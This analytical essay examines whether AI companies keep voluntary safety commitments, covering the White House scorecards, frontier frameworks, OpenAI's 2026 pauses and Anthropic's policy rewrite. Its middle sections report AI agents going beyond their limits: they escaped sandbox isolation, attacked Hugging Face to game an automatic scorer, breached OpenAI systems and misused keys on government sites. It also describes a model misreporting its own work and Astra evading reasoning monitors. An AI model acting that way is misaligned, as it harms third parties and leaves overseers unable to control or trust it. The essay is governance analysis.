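The mathematical version of the objection starts from an imaginary checker that can always tell correctly whether running a given program will harm people. Any harmless program can be built into a new one that runs it to the end and then does something terrible. The new program causes harm only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any harmless program will ever finish. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can do that, so the checker cannot exist. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021),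 by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses an argument of this kind.

This rules out a checker that works for every program, but a developer only has to make a case for one program. Programmers have proved important properties of particular software, including the core of an operating system, by designing it with the proof in mind. But nobody designs large AI models that way, and there is no precise mathematical definition of "harm" to use in a proof.

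The practical version of the objection is harder to answer. If a model passes *n* independent tests, they support 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate were *p*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.) To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need it to pass about three million tests in a row. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

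Supporters can reply that hardly anyone is asking for proof. Developers' frameworks require a convincing argument, and the Statement on Superintelligence requires a consensus of scientists, who regularly reach consensus without proof. Since 1962, drug companies in the United States have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a new medicine works. That burden is heavy, but it isn't a ban, because regulators still approve dozens of drugs a year even though roughly nine in ten of those that enter human trials never reach the market.

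The comparison with drug approval is only partly reassuring, because drug regulators and companies agree on what a good trial looks like, and there is no agreed equivalent yet for a superintelligent AI. If evidence of safety turned out to be unobtainable, the duty to provide it would work as a ban until that changed. Supporters can accept this openly, since being unable to show that something won't cause a catastrophe is a fairly good reason not to build it. In return, they should describe the evidence that would change their minds. A campaigner who can't imagine any such evidence wants a ban and would do better to argue for one directly.

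## When AI companies kept or broke their commitments

A company can keep some safety promises just by publishing a document, but to keep others it has to delay a model it wants to sell. Most of the evidence from 2023 to mid-2026 is about documents. It helps to show whether the promises are definite enough to check (the argument's first premise) and whether outsiders notice departures and demand reasons (the second). It is of little use for testing the fourth premise, that going ahead without an accepted excuse hurts an actor more than restraint would, because publishing a document is almost no burden for a large company. OpenAI's delays in the summer and autumn of 2026 are a much better test of that premise.

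### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

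The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already closer to the first group's business practices, which is the selection objection described earlier.

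The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The study gives the average score as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The companies did next worst on a promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

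By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. The highest score, 92.2 per cent, was for helping people to recognise AI-made sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and mostly passed by default.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its models from theft. But outsiders checking whether a company kept its word have only the same public evidence, and for most of these companies, that evidence did not show whether they protected their models at all.

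The evidence here also counts against the first premise. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, nearly a quarter, largely because the commitments were vague. For instance, companies had promised to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. If two researchers with a shared rubric disagree this often, a journalist will find it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

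### Frameworks by the Paris deadline

The Seoul promise was easier to check because companies had committed to a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, includes ten of the sixteen original signatories, and all ten seem to have published something by the deadline. That is a decent result for a promise with no penalty, given that only three companies had a framework before Seoul.

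The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, used a stricter standard. It checked the documents against every part of the promise and concluded that most of the sixteen companies had fallen short, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Mistral had published no framework. Meta had published one, but Midas did not think it delivered everything the company had agreed to. xAI had published a draft that applied only to future models and promised to revise it within three months. It missed that deadline as well, and published a final version in August 2025.

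Mistral does not appear to have lost customers or investors by ignoring its promise to publish a framework. Companies that kept the promise also gave up little, since a few employees can write a framework in a few months and having one does not slow any model down. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers had since published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. It also notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the companies may have been motivated more by the law than by their promise.

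### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is where developers normally describe a model's safety tests. Google had promised such reports at the White House and, in Seoul, openness about how it handled severe risks.

The news site TechCrunch pointed out the omission on 3 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, replied that Google had tested the model for safety but considered this an "experimental" release, and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. Anyone with an account could already use the model. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card, which several AI policy specialists criticised as thin. It published a fuller version on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised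 by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

The eventual report was fairly good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares how developers describe their tests for chemical and biological risks, counts it among the most detailed reports published that spring. Google published the results of its framework tests for Gemini 3 Pro at about the same time as it released the model in November 2025.

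Outsiders noticed within days and asked for a reason, and Google produced the document a few weeks later. This is reasonable evidence for the second premise. But Google kept selling the model throughout, giving up only the convenience of publishing late, and the fuller report appeared too late for anyone to use it to argue against the release.

### Findings that companies did not answer

Some outsiders also test the models themselves. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what companies did about the results. It covered 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer.

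The paper rates 179 of these hazards as significant. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company said it had added because of the finding. The paper documents some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved anything binding.

This study counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a flaw quietly or without crediting whoever found it, so the 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. It is a better estimate of how often they do not explain themselves, which is what matters for a burden of justification. Outsiders who spot a problem often get no answer, even when an expert has put it in writing.

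Outsiders also lack reliable ways to check what happens inside a company, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's poor monitoring of its own tests came to light only because of a break-in at another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test's creators thought some of the problems might be impossible. OpenAI used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. Many copies of the models worked on the problems as agents, acting for long periods without a person directing them.

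The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they began leaving messages for one another in a file-sharing system and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research analysed the records and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that some 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

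According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and admitted it publicly the next day. In May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

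Some OpenAI employees had been worried for months. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two of them had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

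By this point OpenAI had had a safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, for more than two years. Employees had asked for a justification, and executives had given one that would have sounded terrible in public, but only the employees heard it. The framework also gave the employees little to cite. It required safeguards before release for models at the "High" capability threshold, and during development only at "Critical", the next threshold up. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, so a test of an internal model could be dangerously lax without clearly breaking the company's public promise.

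Many people called for an explanation once the attack was public. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report and published 37 pages on 26 August, but left out the instructions it had given the agents. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. But Hugging Face had noticed the break-in because it was the victim, and it had every reason to report it. A dangerous training run that harms nobody at first would have no victim to notice and report it.

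### OpenAI slows down

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which cites the framework as the basis for the company's response. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, and said it would have government agencies test the model. The framework's requirement applies to a model that "reaches" the threshold, so OpenAI arguably acted earlier than it had to.

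Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that the slowdown was larger than this. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of its work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models used.

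This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary framework can restrain a frontier developer. OpenAI set the threshold years before any of its models could reach it. When a model approached the threshold, the company said so within a day, held back work it wanted to do and cited its own rule as the reason. At the time, it was preparing for an expected stock market flotation and competing with Anthropic, which was not pausing. The case clearly meets the first requirement of the earlier test for changed conduct, because OpenAI gave something up. OpenAI also cited its commitment, as the second requires.

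### What the framework added

The case is weaker on the third requirement, that no rival explanation be enough on its own. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training systems more secure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, and OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August, so the Critical threshold cannot have prompted the pause. It was natural to connect the two because OpenAI announced the two-week pause eleven days after its warning about Astra.

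The wider slowdown had also begun before the threshold became a factor. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. He spoke on 5 August, the day before the finding about Astra.

OpenAI had several other reasons to slow down. Its agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and any company would want to fix that before training a model that was better at hacking. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has promoted a bill, introduced in Congress in July, that would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Staff were leaving too.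 Andrew Freedman of the AI safety organisation Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

These explanations do not cover every step equally well.

| What OpenAI did | When | Main reason it gave | Would the incident explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | From July | Securing its training systems | Yes |
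| Paused Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | The Critical threshold | Only partly |
| Held its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The incident and Astra's possible rating | Probably |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and release | Until 3 September | The Critical threshold | Only partly |

The framework probably made the most difference to the restrictions on Astra. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have fixed the systems that failed in July and carried on with the new model. The threshold required the company to treat Astra as dangerous because of what it could do, before it had harmed anyone. The threshold also gave outsiders a specific question to follow up. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, so it eventually had to say whether the model had reached that level, and on 1 September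 it confirmed that it had.

The comparison with Anthropic gives some support to this reading. Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. But Anthropic had removed a promise to pause training from its framework that February, and on 14 August it said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI, whose framework still required safeguards during development, stopped some of its work. However, OpenAI's incident was much more serious, and Anthropic may be right that its safeguards were better. Two companies are too few to tell which of these explains the difference.

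Even without the framework, OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped for the two weeks that began in July, since it stopped before the threshold was an issue. It would probably also have made some of the same security improvements for Astra, but more quietly and perhaps with less delay. Internal records from early August could show how much the framework mattered in the company's discussions, but none are public. In the only internal messages on testing that reporters have described, executives put the release schedule first.

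### Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It had restarted its largest training run six days earlier.

The release did not break the framework, which lets OpenAI release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI published evidence that its safeguards met this standard. In one experiment, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

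OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because the monitors read a model's written reasoning and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards for the release, but the company went ahead with it, partly because Astra broke security restrictions less often in OpenAI's other tests.

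Reasonable people could disagree about that decision, but nobody outside the company had a say in it. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework changed when and how OpenAI released Astra, and may well have made it safer, but it did not give anyone whose interests differed from OpenAI's the chance to reject its reasons.

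Holding back also did OpenAI fairly little harm. A few weeks' delay hurts a company in a close race, but Astra was still ready to sell in early September. Going ahead with a poor excuse would have been unusually damaging, because OpenAI was already in the middle of a scandal. The case shows that the fourth premise can hold under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence that the premise would hold for a delay of a year, or for a company whose models have not recently broken into someone else's servers.

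### A second pause and a withheld model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while searching American government websites. In one case, agents had found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards. The stated trigger was again a set of incidents, and Condon's report does not mention a capability threshold. President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the government was not demanding a halt.

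Three days later, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Researchers had found during internal testing that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay and quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

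Giving up a finished model weeks before its launch is a much bigger sacrifice than writing a framework. Yet the decision is harder to credit to a particular commitment than the restrictions on Astra were. Dishonesty and overreach are behavioral faults that a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not detect, and outsiders had never seen Jain's "bar". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work. It made the announcement a day before the industry's leaders met President Trump at the White House, when looking careful was especially valuable. And since the company said it would concentrate on making even more capable future models safer, it may have lost only a few months of sales.

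OpenAI responded differently to two internal warnings, although it had a published framework both times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed concerns about testing, and executives told them that the schedule came first. In September, researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company dropped its launch date. By then, executives who overruled their researchers would have had to expect the decision to become public and do real damage, which perhaps explains the change better than any clause in the framework. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) predicted that if anyone sued over the attacks, the report of the earlier warnings would be the first exhibit.

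## How AI companies excuse departures and rewrite commitments

When Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, it said in a footnote that it would not relax a model's protections on the grounds that rivals' models had made dangerous information easier to get. Anthropic (2023) feared that allowing this excuse would lead to a "race to the bottom". The company might still relax the protections for other reasons, such as an improvement in the world's defences against biological attack.

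By February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made a rival's carelessness a possible reason for taking fewer precautions themselves. This counts against the argument's third premise, that accepted excuses are scarce, because almost every developer can describe some rival as careless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic allowed for a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In that case it would consult governments and publish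 its reasons as far as possible.

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. The later version, which remains in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), covers any developer that is about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge how risky AI systems had become, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the American government to regulate them.

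Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans, which don't depend on anyone else, include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The recommendations include security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

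Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely situation and the one where a promise to hold back would be hardest to keep.

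### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's full explanation (2026) is better, and describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was inconclusive, and stronger models are available before such trials end. The company had applied stricter safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade rivals or governments to act on such ambiguous evidence.

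Some of the security that the old policy envisaged may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the next level of safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and openly changed the promise instead.

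*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, describes another of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it.

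Other critics object that Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in this way. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what.

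The critics also argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Taken literally, this would mean that no voluntary promise counts as a commitment, even those that governments and companies have kept. But a promise can still restrain a company that is free to change it, if changing it is painful enough.

The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had done so. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue that it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement.

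This was less serious than it looks, because crossing the threshold would not have required a pause if the company could make the case, and Anthropic had just published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered some of the same issues. The next threshold was a bigger threat to its plans because it required protection against theft by governments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

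In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Before lowering them, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

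These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. A company that used the provision would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards, which would invite reporters to ask why. But the framework also lets rivals' conduct influence decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards for a release are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the rival do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might learn of the comparison that way.

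Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change, in which OpenAI stopped requiring tests on fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training on a particular task) unless it planned to release the model's weights. He complained that the company had left this out of its list of changes. If he was right, the omission matters because outsiders can't demand reasons for a change they haven't noticed.

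Google DeepMind had made a similar move in February 2025. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, it would pause work or take other steps to keep the model within safe limits. The 2025 revision describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one company adopts them. The company added that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. This reasoning is strongest for theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's, and weaker for accidents, which can happen at any company.

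| Framework | What a careless rival changes | What the company must do to use the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency | Consult governments and publish its case where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | It may lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may not adopt some protections | No set procedure |
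| OpenAI, 2025 | It may lower its safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It need not follow the strictest recommendations | Explain the comparison and, if it matters a lot, get the board's approval |

### The argument from competition

All of these provisions rest on roughly the same argument:

1. If this company holds back, a rival will build a comparable model at about the same time anyway.
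2. The rival will take fewer precautions.
3. Holding back would not slow the rival down, or persuade governments and other companies to act.
4. By staying at the frontier, the company can reduce the danger by more than its own model adds to it.

Therefore, the world is safer if the company goes ahead.

If all four premises are true, the argument is sound and can't simply be dismissed as an excuse, because a pause would be a gesture that left other people worse off. But a company needs evidence for each premise at the time it wants to go ahead. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved forward, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it thought such a situation likely.

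The first premise depends on the length of the delay. A rival six months behind cannot take the lead during a delay of a few weeks, like OpenAI's with Astra. The third premise may also be too pessimistic. Williams and Freund point out that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly shown that the company took the danger seriously, and could have moved others to act. The fourth premise is the hardest to check, and the people judging it usually own shares in the company.

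How much risk a developer adds by going ahead also depends on the kind of harm. Once one developer lets anybody use a model that can design a pathogen, a second unguarded model probably makes little difference, because a terrorist needs only one. But suppose the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, and that each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this way. If four go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8 per cent. If the fifth joins in, it rises to about 9.6 per cent. The fifth adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2 points it would add if it were the only developer. "Others are doing it" is therefore a reasonable argument about misuse of abilities that are already widely available, but a poor one about accidents.

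OpenAI would catch this difference if it carefully applied its condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. In its 2024 footnote, Anthropic assumed that its own contribution to that risk would be small.

The larger problem is that almost every developer can use the argument. Among five developers who differ in how careful they are, four can truthfully point to a less careful one, and the fifth can say it has to catch up before it can be careful. Each also treats the others' decision to go ahead as fixed, although the others are going ahead partly for the same reason. All five could then give responsible-sounding reasons for training models that none of them would have trained alone.

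A requirement to stay safer than the rival limits the damage only a little. If the least careful developer has very weak safeguards, every other developer could in principle weaken its own until they are just slightly stronger.

Such a widely available excuse weakens a norm. Under the earlier inequality, if outsiders catch half of all departures and the audience accepts the excuse nine times in ten, the norm deters a company only if the company would lose more than twenty times as much from a rejected excuse as it would give up through restraint. Nobody has measured how often audiences accept this excuse, but there are signs that it persuades them. Williams and Freund, whose job is to scrutinise such policies, "largely agree" with Anthropic's justification.

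### More honest and less demanding

Karnofsky is right that a footnote about rivals already made Anthropic's old promise conditional. Version 3.0 moves that condition into the main text. Williams and Freund think this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Besides making the condition more visible, Anthropic changed its starting point. Williams and Freund note that it used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements may lead to the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing, but that is normally uncertain because the industry keeps its security and training methods secret. A lack of evidence about rivals used to leave the strict safeguards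 in place, whereas now it leaves Anthropic free to go ahead. The burden of justification therefore falls on tightening safeguards rather than relaxing them.

In exchange, Anthropic has accepted a heavier duty to explain itself. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including some that only its own staff use. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing high risk, and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

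This is more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind promises, and it would give critics useful quotations. It also means Anthropic could publish a report calling the level of risk unacceptable and release the model the same week without breaking its policy. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the reaction that breaking a promise to pause would have.

A conditional promise can be powerful if every rival makes the same one and can check that the others are keeping it. Anthropic's new commitment to match its competitors if they can all show they are safe is a first step toward this. For now it constrains the company very little, because it no longer applies if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards or evidence of them.

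### What rewriting cost

Anthropic mainly lost trust by making the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. This made other companies' promises less believable, although those companies had not changed them. Mowshowitz also asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

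There is little public sign that Anthropic lost customers, investors or many staff over the rewrite. It also faced no legal trouble, partly because it had put its obligations under new state laws into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Some losses would be hard to see, such as researchers who decided not to apply for a job. The revisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind attracted even less attention, probably because neither company dropped a promise as well known as Anthropic's.

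Rewriting a commitment was worthwhile in the earlier illustrative model because the company gained more from going ahead than it lost from criticism. The Anthropic case suggests that the loss can be small even for a company whose reputation depends unusually heavily on safety. Its critics did have some effect, however. In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but no outsider could show that it had failed to do so.

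### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), AI experts graded nine companies in six areas, based on 37 indicators. They used the American university grading scale, in which an A is worth 4.0 points.

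| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

No company did better than a D+ in "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that might escape human control, and six of the nine got an F.

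These grades measure the quality of a company's safety work as a whole, so they can miss a weakened promise. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ after it abandoned its promise to pause, and it still had the best grade for its framework. Openness may explain part of this. Information sharing has more indicators than any other area, and Anthropic's B+ there was the highest grade any company got in any area. A company that weakens a promise but explains the change at length may therefore regain some of the marks it loses.

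Letter grades can also make small differences look larger than they are. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The experts' grades are judgements, and the institute that organises the grading has a position on what companies ought to do. The claim that commitments have weakened therefore rests mostly on the wording of the frameworks, which anyone can compare. The index is more useful for showing how far apart the companies are, and so how easily most of them can point to a less careful rival.

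### Drifting without an excuse

An organisation can also abandon caution without realising it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers argued that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but by then engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

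Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did before the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four causes in those cases and find all four in AI development: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and regulators who lose their independence. Companies treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe, and they write and enforce the rules meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the work of certifying its aircraft.

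The inequality leaves out the case this argument describes, a team that has stopped seeing a practice as risky. Such a team doesn't know that it is considering a departure, so it never weighs *p*, *q*, *L* and *R*, and harsher criticism of departures won't deter it. This account fits well with the executives who told worried OpenAI employees in 2026 that testing had to keep to the release schedule, because the employees had to argue for delay while nobody had to defend the schedule.

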